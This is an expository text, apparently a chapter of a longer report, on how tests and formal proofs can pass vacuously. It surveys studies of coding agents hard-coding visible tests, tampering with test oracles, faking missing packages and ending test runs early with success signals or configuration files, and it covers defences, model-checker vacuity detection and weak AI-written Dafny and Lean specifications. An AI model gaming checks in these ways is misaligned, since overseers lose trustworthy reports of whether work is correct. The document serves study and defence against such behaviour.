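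Gemini made all of the deletions. It deleted the test script only after its solution had passed, and the solution was correct every time, so the deletions gained it nothing. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini had learned to tidy up its own test files and did the same with files that weren't its own. They classify this as undesirable behaviour but not as reward hacking. On the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, hard-coding rose to between 22% and 44%, but no agent deleted a test file. So the agents in this experiment could have deleted tests in order to pass, but none did. However, each agent had only ten minutes per problem, and contest problems come with far fewer files than a large software project, where a missing test is easier to overlook.

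*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also uses tasks that have honest solutions, but its tasks are longer and have several linked steps. It sorts exploits into six categories. Whether tasks have honest solutions matters when comparing cheating rates, because an agent that cheats when it has no honest way to pass may not cheat when it has one.

*SpecBench* measures something else again. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined those features, as a real user would. The score for reward hacking is a subtraction:

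gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden test scores was often large. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. In one extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It instead produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but discarded it because its visible score was lower.

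This gap does not isolate the effect of removing tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute it mainly to programs whose parts don't work together, "not test manipulation". In one database program, for example, each type of query worked alone but combinations failed, so the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Poor design without any attempt to cheat would produce the same gap, so "reward hacking" is too broad a label for the whole gap. The case is still relevant to the size of a domain. From the start, the visible tests covered only part of what the program had to do, so an agent could pass all of them without removing any.

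### Evidence from training

Developers who train coding agents have their own reason to classify cheating, because rewarding a false success teaches the model to repeat it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined a Qwen model's recorded actions on software tasks for seven types of suspicious behaviour. The model tampered with the test oracle, the part that determines whether an output is right, in 3.69% of attempts, and with the wider evaluation software in 8.25%. It fitted the program too closely to the visible tests in 30% of attempts and searched the project's history for clues in 21.11%.

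The two tampering rates do not show how many attempts deleted or skipped a test. The model passed about 60% of all attempts, but only 47% of those with oracle tampering and 41% of those with evaluation tampering. The team had already closed some known loopholes, which may be why attempts with tampering did not pass more often. Models may also tamper more when a task is too hard for them, in which case those attempts would have a low pass rate whether or not the tampering helped.

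In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how often models end a test run early, separately from other exploits. They trained four small open models on 1,461 programming problems with a grader that had known weaknesses. A program could pass by stopping the test process with a success signal, returning an object that equals everything, or adding a configuration file that reported failures as passes. Before this training, the models had learned of these exploits from synthetic documents about the grading software.

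The researchers confirmed a cheat only if the code contained one of the exploits, passed the weak grader, and failed a strict one. The strict grader called the program directly and compared each answer with the expected one. It counted a failure if the program stopped before returning an answer.

All four models learned to cheat. Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B mostly did so by ending the run early, while the larger of two Qwen models mainly used the configuration file. Hu and colleagues then showed the cheating models' programs to other models as examples. After seeing three programs from the Gemma model, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 21.4% of its submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 in 18% and GPT-5.5 in 0.6%. These figures count all confirmed cheats, not only early exits, which were the Gemma model's main exploit. After seeing three programs from the larger Qwen model, Gemini 3.1 Pro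 cheated in 69.1% of its submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 51.5%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like part of an ordinary test setup that another programmer might reuse, whereas a command to exit has no obvious connection to the problem. If so, reviewers should notice early exits more easily. On hard problems, though, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the exit trick from one to the next, and the code accumulated more persuasive justifications along the way.

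The experiment shows that models can learn to end tests early and that the habit can spread. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers taught the models about the exploits and chose a grader that rewarded using them. Baker and colleagues' observations at OpenAI are better evidence that training can produce skipped tests and early exits without this setup.

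### Making a missing test count as a failure

The simplest defence is for a test runner to require that there is at least one test, as well as that every test passes. Pytest, a popular runner for Python, exits with status 5 instead of 0 when it finds no tests. Jest, a runner for JavaScript, also reports failure if it finds none, although a user can change this with the passWithNoTests option.

Returning an error when no tests are found protects better against a misspelt folder name than against a determined agent, which can avoid the error by leaving one trivial test. If pytest finds ten tests and skips them all, it still exits with status 0 because it found tests. An agent can also write code that ends the whole process with status 0 before pytest can return a different status.

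Comparing the number of tests before and after the agent's work catches simple deletions. To catch skipped tests and early exits as well, the grader has to count the tests that finished, not just the tests that exist. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), the readiness check in Repo2Run, an agent that prepares software projects to run, has pytest list the tests without running them. A full list shows that pytest could find the tests, but none of them has to pass.

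Counts also miss substitutions. If a project has 40 tests and an agent replaces two failing ones with two that always pass, there are still 40 tests and all of them pass. A grader can prevent this by fixing a list of named tests, T₀, before the agent starts, and requiring:

for all t in T₀, t ran and t passed

Deleting a test now makes the goal false, because the test is still on the list and did not run. Skipping the test or ending the run before the test starts has the same effect.

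*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small coding model with fixed sets of tests of this general kind. Each task has one group of tests that fail on the original program and should pass after the repair, and another group that already pass and should continue to pass, which protects existing features. If GenProg had been given tests of the second kind for POST requests, it could not have repaired the web server by removing POST support.

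A list of required test names is not enough if the agent can change what those tests check. Suppose a test checks each of 50 examples in a file. If the agent empties the file, the test finds no wrong answers and still passes under its original name. The grader therefore has to run the tests, with their data and settings, from a copy that the agent cannot alter. Zhong and colleagues tried a version of this by restoring the original tests before scoring. It worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by modifying tests, but it did not stop agents from recognising particular tests or rigging comparisons.

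A fixed list can also block legitimate changes. When a programmer removes an obsolete feature, its tests should be removed too, and an agent that corrects a faulty test may be helping its user. Gabor and colleagues make this point about problems whose tests reject valid answers. In these cases, someone has to approve changes to the list.

An agent can't edit hidden tests or copy their answers. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. There may still be too few hidden tests to catch an incomplete solution. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude's partial solutions passed both the visible and the hidden cases. Kim and colleagues extracted requirements from the descriptions of FrogNano's training tasks. Even in the last batch, which had the best coverage, only 37.6% of the requirements matched at least one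 test. An agent that can't remove any tests may therefore pass all of them while leaving most of the stated requirements unmet.

When Zhao and colleagues gave agents additional visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database task but rose by 25 points for the compiler task.

Another defence is to check how the agent reached its result. The Qwen Team logged each command and file change during training and penalised suspicious shortcuts. Across three sets of tasks, the share of attempts that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor detected shortcuts before and after, so a passing attempt that used a shortcut it could not recognise would count as a clean success. To address this, the team regularly reviewed new attempts and added to the monitor's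 list.

Agents also cheat less when they have an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and report a flawed task to a person. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Matter found something similar with projects that needed a software package the agent could not legitimately obtain. In one existing system, agents faked the missing package in all 16 runs when no rule forbade it, and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt included a rule against it. In a simpler system that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models did not cheat in any of 16 runs.

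## How model checkers detect a specification that holds vacuously

A grader can count finished tests to catch a coding agent that skips some, but hardware engineers who verify a design mathematically have no list of tests to count. They use a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of the design and reports success if no run breaks the requirement. A requirement that starts with "if" therefore passes when the "if" part isn't true in any run. Researchers have worked since the 1990s on detecting such passes automatically.

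### A design that never issues a request

A model checker works on a model of the design, which is a graph of the states the design can be in. Each state records which signals are on, such as "request" or "ack", short for acknowledgement. Arrows lead from each state to the states that can come next. Every state has at least one arrow leading out of it, so a run is an endless path through the graph. The engineer writes the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with operators for time:

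| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AX p | p holds in every possible next state |
| AG p | p holds in every state that the design can reach |
| AF p | On every run, p holds now or at some later time |

The letter A means the claim covers all runs. Formulas about a single run use X, G and F without the A. If a formula fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks it.

Consider a rule that an acknowledgement must follow every request at the next step:

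AG(request → AX ack)

Suppose the design never issues a request, perhaps because the engineer's model of the surrounding equipment keeps the reset signal on. No run contains a request without an acknowledgement, so the formula passes. It would pass even if the engineer had forgotten the acknowledgement circuit. This is antecedent failure, which Beatty and Bryant described in 1994.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, as Gurfinkel and Chechik recount in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the engineer's model of whatever surrounds the design). Beer and colleagues also studied examples of how the remaining specifications passed,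 and found problems with about 10% of them.

Suppose an engineer checks 100 formulas, of which 20 pass vacuously, 50 pass non-vacuously and 30 fail. At IBM's rates, about five of the 50 non-vacuous passes would also hide a problem, so about 25 of the 70 passes would be misleading. These rates come from one laboratory's experience in the 1990s, not from a controlled study. However, Gurfinkel and Chechik cite a later case study by Purandare and Somenzi as further evidence that the problem is serious.

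### Replacing part of a formula

Antecedent failure concerns formulas with an "if". Beer and colleagues extended the idea to other temporal formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi later generalised it. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as "ack" or "AX ack". Write M ⊨ φ for "design M satisfies formula φ", and φ[ψ ← x] for the formula φ with x in place of its subformula ψ. Then ψ does not affect φ in M if:

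M ⊨ φ[ψ ← x] for every x

A formula passes vacuously if it passes and at least one of its subformulas does not affect it. There are endlessly many possible replacements, but when each subformula appears only once, a checker has to try just one for each of the smallest subformulas:

1. Check the original formula. If it fails, return the counterexample and stop.
2. List the smallest subformulas, which are the individual signals.
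3. Rewrite each "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", and count the negations that apply to each signal. The signal has positive polarity if the number is even and negative polarity if it is odd.
4. Replace a positive signal by "false", or a negative one by "true", leaving the rest of the formula alone.
5. Check the new formula on the same design. If it passes, the original formula passed vacuously.

In the example, step 3 turns "request → AX ack" into "¬request ∨ AX ack". One negation applies to "request", so it is negative, and none applies to "ack", so it is positive. Replacing "ack" by "false" gives:

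AG(request → AX false)

Every state has a next state, and "false" cannot hold there, so AX false is false. The new formula therefore means AG(¬request), or "there is never a request". The design that never issues a request satisfies it, so the checker reports that the original formula passed vacuously.

Replacing "request" with "true" gives AG(AX ack), which requires an acknowledgement at every step after the first, even without a request. The table shows how the two replacements classify different designs.

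| Design | Original formula | "ack" replaced by false | "request" replaced by true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never issues a request and never acknowledges | Passes | Passes | Fails | Vacuous pass |
| Issues requests and acknowledges only after a request | Passes | Fails | Fails | Non-vacuous pass |
| Issues requests and acknowledges at every step | Passes | Fails | Passes | Vacuous pass |
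| Leaves some requests unanswered | Fails | Not needed | Not needed | Counterexample |

The same test works on the charity's goal that everyone on the food register is fed. Replacing "fed" with a property nobody can have produces a goal that holds only when the register is empty.

### Why one replacement is enough

Making a positive subformula true in more states can make the whole formula easier to satisfy but never harder. "False" is true in no states, so it is the hardest replacement for "ack". A design that passes with "false" in place of "ack" would pass with any other replacement, including a signal from an unrelated part of the chip. The reverse holds for a negative subformula, so "true" is the hardest replacement. In "every member of D has P", D is negative and P is positive, which is why removing members of D can make the statement true but never false.

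For a given design, Gurfinkel and Chechik express this as a function that maps each replacement x to "pass" or "fail". As x moves from "false" towards "true", the result can change at most once. If "false" and "true" give the same result, so does every replacement between them. Once the original formula has passed, the checker has to test only whichever of these two replacements could fail.

Testing the smallest subformulas also covers the larger ones. If replacing AX ack with any other subformula does not affect whether the formula holds, then replacing "ack" does not either, because that only turns AX ack into another subformula. A checker that tests "ack" will therefore find any vacuity in AX ack.

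The example needs three checks instead of one, because the original formula and its two replacements are each checked. *LASA* (2025), which applies these ideas to hardware security requirements written with the help of language models, gives the general bound. If checking a formula of length n takes time C, checking it for vacuity takes time at most proportional to C × n. This is practical for short formulas. *Timed Vacuity*, which extends vacuity to requirements with real-time limits, describes vacuity detection as part of most industrial model-checking tools.

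### Interesting witnesses

When a replaced formula fails, its counterexample also shows how the system meets the original requirement. A counterexample to "there is never a request" is a run that contains a request. The original formula holds on every run, so in this run an acknowledgement follows the request at the next step. The checker finds this example without any extra search. Researchers call such a run an interesting witness, which Kupferman's *Sanity checks in formal verification* defines as a witness that satisfies the specification non-vacuously.

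An engineer who reads the run may find a fault that the formula does not mention. For example, the acknowledgement may arrive on time but go to the wrong device, or the request may appear only during a start-up routine that real users never trigger. Beer and colleagues found problems behind about 10% of the non-vacuous passes by studying such witnesses.

A single run cannot always show that every part of a formula matters. Suppose a design must acknowledge every request, and it picks one of two modes when it starts. In busy mode it issues requests and always keeps the acknowledgement signal on. In quiet mode it issues no requests and never turns the signal on. The design as a whole satisfies the requirement non-vacuously, because replacing "ack" by "false" makes the formula fail in busy mode and replacing "request" by "true" makes it fail in quiet mode. Yet each run satisfies the requirement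 vacuously. A tool that required a single interesting witness would therefore find none, and the engineer has to look at one run for each signal.

### Signals that appear more than once

Replacing a signal by "true" or "false" can give the wrong answer when the signal appears with both polarities. Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss this formula, based on work by Armoni and colleagues:

AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p)

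The formula means that, in every state, p is either on in all possible next states or off in all of them. Replacing p with "true" makes the first half always hold, and replacing it with "false" makes the second half always hold. Both replaced formulas pass in any design, so the simple test finds that p makes no difference, even though the formula is only about p. The test misses the hardest case, which is a signal that is on in one next state and off in another.

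One could instead try every formula that temporal logic can express as a replacement, but then the result depends on what else the model contains. For example, the requirement AG(p → AX p) means that once p is on, it stays on. In a design with only one state, nothing ever changes, so every replacement that mentions only the design's own signals passes, and the requirement is vacuous in p. If an unrelated blinking warning light is added to the model, replacing p with the light gives "once the light is on, it stays on", which fails. The requirement is then no longer vacuous, although nothing relevant has changed. Adding an operator for "at the previous step" to the logic can change the result in a similar way.

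In 2003 Armoni and colleagues solved these problems for formulas about one run at a time. They replaced the subformula with a new signal x and required the formula to hold for every on-off pattern of x. The warning light no longer makes a difference, because these patterns already include blinking. For these formulas, the new test is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking.

Gurfinkel and Chechik found that this approach still fails for formulas about several possible futures. The one-state design has only one possible future, so the next value of x is always settled, whatever the pattern. If an engineer replaces that state with two interchangeable copies, each of which can lead to itself or the other, the same temporal formulas hold in both models. But x can now be on in one copy and off in the other, so its next value is not settled, and the vacuity result changes.

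They solve this by requiring the replaced formula to hold for every pattern of x in every model that behaves the same way as the original. Duplicating a state or attaching an unrelated component then cannot change the result. In the worst case, the time needed to check this definition grows exponentially for CTL, the widely used logic of the request example, and doubly exponentially for the more general CTL*. However, for formulas that use only the "all runs" operator, detecting a vacuous pass can be reduced to ordinary model checking. When a subformula appears only once, all these definitions agree, so the five-step procedure is reliable for the request example.

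Even under the newer definitions, vacuity can depend on how an engineer words a formula. Samer and Veith point out that one of two logically equivalent specifications can be vacuous while the other is not. In propositional logic, "p" is equivalent to "p and (p or q)". When p is true, the longer version passes vacuously because q makes no difference, but the shorter version has no q to test. Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin observe in *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) that no definition of vacuity is universally accepted, and they criticise all the existing ones for this dependence on wording.

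Sometimes the extra wording is the fault. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if a change of this kind turns it into a simpler one with the same meaning, and shows that this is equivalent to the specification passing vacuously in every system that satisfies it. For example, "the machine stays idle until it is not idle or reports an error" means the same as "at some time the machine is not idle or reports an error", because the machine must be idle up to the first moment when it isn't. An engineer can find this kind of vacuity before there is a design to check.

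### Conditions that unfold over several steps

A condition can go unmet even though every signal in it occurs. Suppose a specification requires an acknowledgement after requests at two consecutive steps. If a design issues many requests but never at two consecutive steps, the specification holds vacuously. A check that only confirms that the request signal sometimes comes on would miss this.

Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah named this temporal antecedent failure in a 2007 paper of the same title. They defined it more narrowly than vacuity in general because engineers considered only some of the vacuities that tools detected to be problems. Detection was also slow for some logics, so engineers could wait a long time for results that did not interest them. The definition covers only conditions that never come true in full.

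In a later study, *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) report that, in their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. They detect it using the automaton, a kind of state machine, that the model checker has already built for the original formula. The extra running time was negligible in their experiments. The tool can also explain the vacuity, which helps an engineer find out why the condition never came true. However, the method doesn't look for other kinds of vacuity, such as that of the design that acknowledges at every step.

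### Changing the design instead of the formula

Vacuity checking changes the specification and keeps the design fixed, but engineers can also do the reverse. Ball and Kupferman explain in *Vacuity in Testing* that if a changed design, or mutant, still satisfies the specification, the specification does not cover the part that changed. For example, AG(request → AX ack) would still hold if a designer reversed the behaviour of an error light, so the designer needs another requirement to cover the light.

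The two techniques can reveal the same fault. In the design that never issues a request, the formula would pass no matter how an engineer changed the acknowledgement signal. A vacuity check reports that "ack" does not affect whether the formula passes, while a coverage check reports that the formula does not constrain the acknowledgement circuit.

Something similar happened in testing when GenProg removed a web server's POST feature, which the original tests did not cover. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking is now standard in commercial model checkers, but no equivalent exists for the hand-written commands and test suites that usually decide whether an AI agent's work is acceptable.

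### Contradictory assumptions in program proofs

Coverage also helps with deductive verification, in which a tool tries to prove that source code meets its specification. In Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, programmers write preconditions and postconditions next to the code. The verifier gives a solver the assumptions about the code and the claim that the goal is false, and the solver checks whether these statements can all be true. If they can't, the goal follows from the assumptions. But if the assumptions already contradict each other, the statements can't all be true whatever the goal is, so the verifier can prove any goal.

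Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, describe a function that is supposed to find a number in a list. Its postcondition requires the position it returns to lie strictly between two given positions. If a programmer calls it on the list [42, 43] with positions 0 and 1, the postcondition cannot be true, because no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1. Dafny assumes the postcondition anyway because the function has no code yet, and then "proves" that the item at the returned position is 45, which isn't in the list.

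An older defence, called smoke testing, inserts the claim "false" at various points in a program. If the verifier can prove "false" somewhere, either the assumptions there are contradictory or the program can never reach that point. Tomb and Joshi instead check which statements the solver used. When a solver finds a contradiction, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that is itself contradictory. If the goal is missing from the core, the assumptions contradict each other without it, so the proof is vacuous. If an assumption is missing, the proof did not need it.

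This method uses the proof that the verifier has already found, whereas mutation needs a new proof attempt for each change. It also detects other gaps, as a second example, a binary search, shows. The programmer assumes that the list is sorted, but the specification requires only that the program never read outside the list, so Dafny reports that the assumption is unnecessary. The analysis also shows that the specification does not constrain the return statements, so the search could return any number and still pass.

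Tomb and Joshi tested the method on four collections of Dafny code. It increased total solving time by about 20% to 73%, mainly because of a few very hard proofs, while the median time changed by −4% to 6%. It also made some proofs less stable. When they repeated verification five times with small, harmless changes to the solver's input, the method increased failures from 18 to 85 in one project and from 13 to 42 in another.

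The method produced 707 warnings. About three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which clutter a specification but do not make a proof vacuous. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny generates. Dafny's developers have since corrected it. Contradictory axioms are more serious than a mistake in one program, because they can affect proofs in programs that contain no mistake. In the one project where a comparison was possible, smoke testing gave 2,897 warnings and the new method gave 78.

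The new method can miss vacuous proofs. A solver does not always return the smallest possible core, so the core may include a goal that the contradiction did not need. Missed vacuous proofs matter more as people rely on language models to write specifications and proofs, because people may then read less of the text themselves.

### When a vacuous pass is intended

Of the 707 warnings, 31 came from intentional proofs by contradiction. In such a proof, the programmer assumes the opposite of a claim and shows that this leads to an impossibility, so the assumptions are meant to contradict each other. Dafny lets programmers mark these proofs to silence the warning.

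Hardware engineers also see vacuity warnings about designs that work properly. Ben-David and Kupferman (2013), in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, repeat an example about a traffic light that must eventually turn green whenever a car approaches:

G(car → F green)

Many traffic lights turn green at regular intervals, whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light satisfies G(car → F green), "whenever a car is waiting, the light eventually turns green". It also satisfies the formula with "car" replaced by "true", which simplifies to GF green, "the light turns green again and again". A vacuity checker therefore warns that the car makes no difference. But engineers use the same standard requirements for many kinds of traffic lights, and the original formula is right for all of them.

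This seems to conflict with Beer and colleagues' report that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. Part of the explanation is that they did not test every subformula, because they thought some replacements would reveal nothing interesting. Later definitions include more subformulas, so they lead to more warnings like the traffic-light one. Ben-David and Kupferman say that false alarms can lead designers to ignore vacuity results, and that some tools report only certain kinds of vacuity to avoid annoying users.

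A condition that never comes true can also be a success, as with the rule about deserters. If a rule requires an alarm whenever a reactor overheats, and the design never lets the reactor overheat, the rule passes vacuously for a good reason. The engineer still learns from the warning that the check provided no evidence about the alarm. To test the alarm, the engineer would have to add to the model a fault that makes the reactor overheat.

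Ben-David and Kupferman propose to rank warnings instead of suppressing them. They imagine a random run in which each signal is on or off with equal probability at each step, independently of everything else. They then calculate the probability that the replaced formula would hold on such a run. A formula that would almost never hold by chance is suspicious when a design satisfies it. For the traffic light, the two replacements are:

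- G(¬car), "no car ever comes". The probability that no car appears in the first n steps is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so this warning gets the highest rank.
- GF green, "the light turns green again and again". This has probability 1 on a random run, so the warning gets the lowest rank.

The ranking is less helpful for the request example, because "there is never a request" and "there is an acknowledgement at every step" both have probability 0. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore also calculate the probabilities without the outer "always", and compare how much each replacement lowers the probability of the original condition. The condition "request → X ack" fails only if there is a request and no acknowledgement at the next step, which has probability 1/4, so it holds with probability 3/4.

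| Condition | Probability of the original | Replacement | New probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car → F green | 1 | "car" by true | 1 | 0 |
| car → F green | 1 | "green" by false | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| request → X ack | 3/4 | "request" by true | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| request → X ack | 3/4 | "ack" by false | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last two rows are still tied. The ranking separates a harmless traffic light from a road without cars, but not a chip that always acknowledges from one that never issues a request. This tie may be reasonable, since an acknowledgement signal that never turns off could also be a fault. However, the ranking wouldn't help an engineer with time for only one warning decide which to investigate.

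Calculating the exact probability of a temporal formula can be very slow, so Ben-David and Kupferman also offer a quick estimate that treats the parts of a formula as independent. For "p or not p", the estimate is 3/4, although the true probability is 1. The estimate for "always (p or not p)" is then 0, which would put a warning about it at the top of the list. They welcome this error because such an odd formula deserves attention. They also found that the estimate can be too high, which might hide a real problem, but they consider these cases rare.

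### What a non-vacuous pass leaves open

Vacuity checks detect an empty domain much better than one that is only too small. Suppose a mistake in the environment allows only one request, just after the design starts. The design acknowledges that request and then turns the acknowledgement signal off. AG(request → AX ack) passes non-vacuously, because neither "request" nor "ack" can be replaced without a failure. The checker can produce an interesting witness, but the engineer has learned nothing about how the design would handle a second request.

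A coverage check may help, since it could show that part of the circuit for later requests does not affect the result. The engineer would then have to find out whether the formula fails to constrain that part or the model never reaches it. Tomb and Joshi face the same ambiguity in software, where an uncovered statement may be unconstrained or unreachable.

A formula can also pass non-vacuously and still be the wrong requirement. Suppose two devices share a connection that only one can use at a time, and each has a rule that an acknowledgement must follow its requests. If both ask at once and the design acknowledges both, each rule passes non-vacuously. The specification lacks a rule that the design must never acknowledge both devices together. Replacing parts of the existing formulas cannot reveal this missing rule, because nobody has written it down. An engineer may notice the problem in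 a witness, but only if that run includes two requests at once.

A vacuity warning also doesn't show whether the missing requests are an accident. An engineer may have modelled the environment badly, or a program that designs circuits automatically may have satisfied the rule the easy way, by preventing requests. The checker gives the same warning in both cases because it examines only the finished design.

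## AI-written specifications and proofs that establish little or nothing

Someone who wants a reliable program can now ask a language model for the code, a formal specification and a proof that the code meets the specification, then run a checker on the proof. The checker rejects invalid proofs, but it cannot compare the specification with what the person wanted. A model can therefore produce a valid proof for a specification that allows almost any program, and the person may not notice without reading the specification.

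### What a valid proof guarantees

A program p meets its specification if:

for all x, Pre(x) → Post(x, p(x))

If a specification's precondition contradicts itself, for example by requiring a list's length to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, no input can meet it, so every program satisfies the specification. Every program also satisfies a specification whose postcondition is true of every possible output, however many inputs meet the precondition.

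Leaving out the postcondition has the same effect. In Dafny, the verification language from the previous section, a programmer writes each postcondition as an "ensures" clause, and the program must satisfy all of them. With no clauses, that requirement is vacuously true, just as Python's `all([])` returns `True`. Here the list of requirements is empty, rather than the set of inputs.

Mathematical theorems can fail in a similar way. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, accepts theorems of this form:

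H₁ and H₂ and … and Hₙ → C

The hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ define what the theorem covers, and C is its conclusion. Contradictory hypotheses, like contradictory assumptions in Dafny, make any conclusion provable, even 2 + 2 = 5.

### A sorting task that the empty list satisfies

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested how well language models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task they call vericoding. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust). A model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

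One Lean task, LC0033, came from an earlier benchmark called CLEVER. The program should sort a list and remove duplicates, so that [5, 3, 5] becomes [3, 5]. For an input l and a result r, the specification has two conditions:

1. For all x, x is in r exactly when x is in l and x occurs once in r.
2. r is in ascending order.

A model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted its proof. The table shows why the first condition holds when l is [5, 3, 5] and r is empty.

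| x | x is in r | x is in l | x occurs once in r | x is in l and occurs once in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | False | True | False | False |
| 5 | False | True | False | False |
| Any other number | False | False | False | False |

The second column matches the last in every row, so the first condition is true. The second condition is also true, as it was for GenProg's empty list.

The order condition is not to blame here. The fault is in the first condition, where "for all x" ranges over every integer and so never has an empty domain. This condition should determine which values belong in the result, but it refers to the result itself. "Exactly when" combines two requirements:

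- If x is in r, then x is in l and occurs once in r.
- If x is in l and occurs once in r, then x is in r.

The first requirement rules out duplicates and invented values. The second is meant to make the program keep every value from the input, but its "if" part already assumes that x is in the result, so every possible output satisfies it.

As a result, the specification accepts any sorted list without duplicates whose values all come from the input. Suppose r is such a list. If x is in r, then x is in l and occurs once in r, so both sides of the first condition are true. If x is not in r, it occurs zero times, so both sides are false. An input with k different values has 2ᵏ such lists, including the empty one. The example in the task file has six different values, so the specification accepts 64 results, only one of which is right.

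The replacement test that hardware engineers use would catch the empty-list program. When r is empty, the first condition holds even if any other statement replaces "x is in l", so it doesn't depend on the input. But the test would not catch a program that returns only the smallest value in the list. That program satisfies the specification non-vacuously but loses most of the data.

A repair separates the rule about which values to keep from the rule about duplicates:

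1. For all x, x is in r exactly when x is in l.
2. For all x, x occurs at most once in r.
3. r is in ascending order.

The empty list now fails for [5, 3, 5], because 3 is in the input but not in the result. The three conditions fix which values appear, how often and in what order, so each input has exactly one correct result.

Calling the model's answer cheating would be harsh, since the task was to satisfy the formal specification. The task file contained an example with the expected output, but as a comment, which Lean ignores. Running the example would have shown that the program was wrong.

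### Weak specifications among the successes

At least one of the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successful solutions by hand for each language and source of tasks. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were poorly translated from another language. So about a quarter of the inspected proofs established something other than what the original task intended.

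One weak specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into one, fixed only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass. In another case, the Dafny original declared some functions without defining them, and the model that translated it into Verus gave them placeholder definitions. A function that should split a text into lines returned the word "dummy" for every text, and the test for valid input accepted every input.

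The hand inspection covered at most about 125 outputs and sampled each source equally, regardless of its size. It also included only successes, where weak specifications are likely to be overrepresented because they are easier to satisfy. For example, if 10 of 100 tasks have weak specifications and a model solves all 10 but only 20 of the other 90, then a third of its successes have weak specifications, compared with a tenth of all tasks.

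Bursuc and colleagues also had to block more direct ways of avoiding a proof. Their software rejected commands such as "assume false", which introduces a contradiction that lets the verifier prove anything, and "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof. It also prevented models from changing a postcondition to "true". The researchers guarded against models commenting out requirements by opening a comment in one part of the file and closing it in another, though no model tried this.

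### Verified programs without a postcondition

A model that writes the specification itself can leave out the postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens in one published system, where a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They reproduced the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three collections. The easiest collection, HumanEval, has 164 short exercises.

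| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The other 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. Dafny proved some useful things about these programs, such as that they terminate, but not that they give the right answer. Most were right anyway, since 92.6% of all programs generated for HumanEval passed its standard tests. That evidence came from the tests, but a user who saw only "99.1% verified" would credit the proofs.

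The system's prompt probably explains much of this. It shows the model an example without a postcondition, followed by statements that compare the program's output with known answers. During verification, Dafny assumes these comparisons hold, and it tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues consider the prompt a plausible cause, although their experiment does not separate its effect from the model's own tendencies. They criticise the use of verifier acceptance as the only measure, not the system itself.

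The figure of 1.9% needs more care than the figure of 94.7%. To decide whether a postcondition is tied to a specification, Vempaty and colleagues look for names. A method with postconditions E₁ to Eₙ passes their test if:

n ≥ 1 and, for some i, Eᵢ mentions a function or condition that the specification defines

A method can fail this test without being vacuous. For example, a method that doubles a number might have the postcondition "result = 2x", which describes the result completely but fails the test because it mentions nothing in a separate file. A method can also pass by mentioning a named condition that is always true. The test therefore measures whether programs follow a convention, whereas a program with no postcondition has no stated result to prove.

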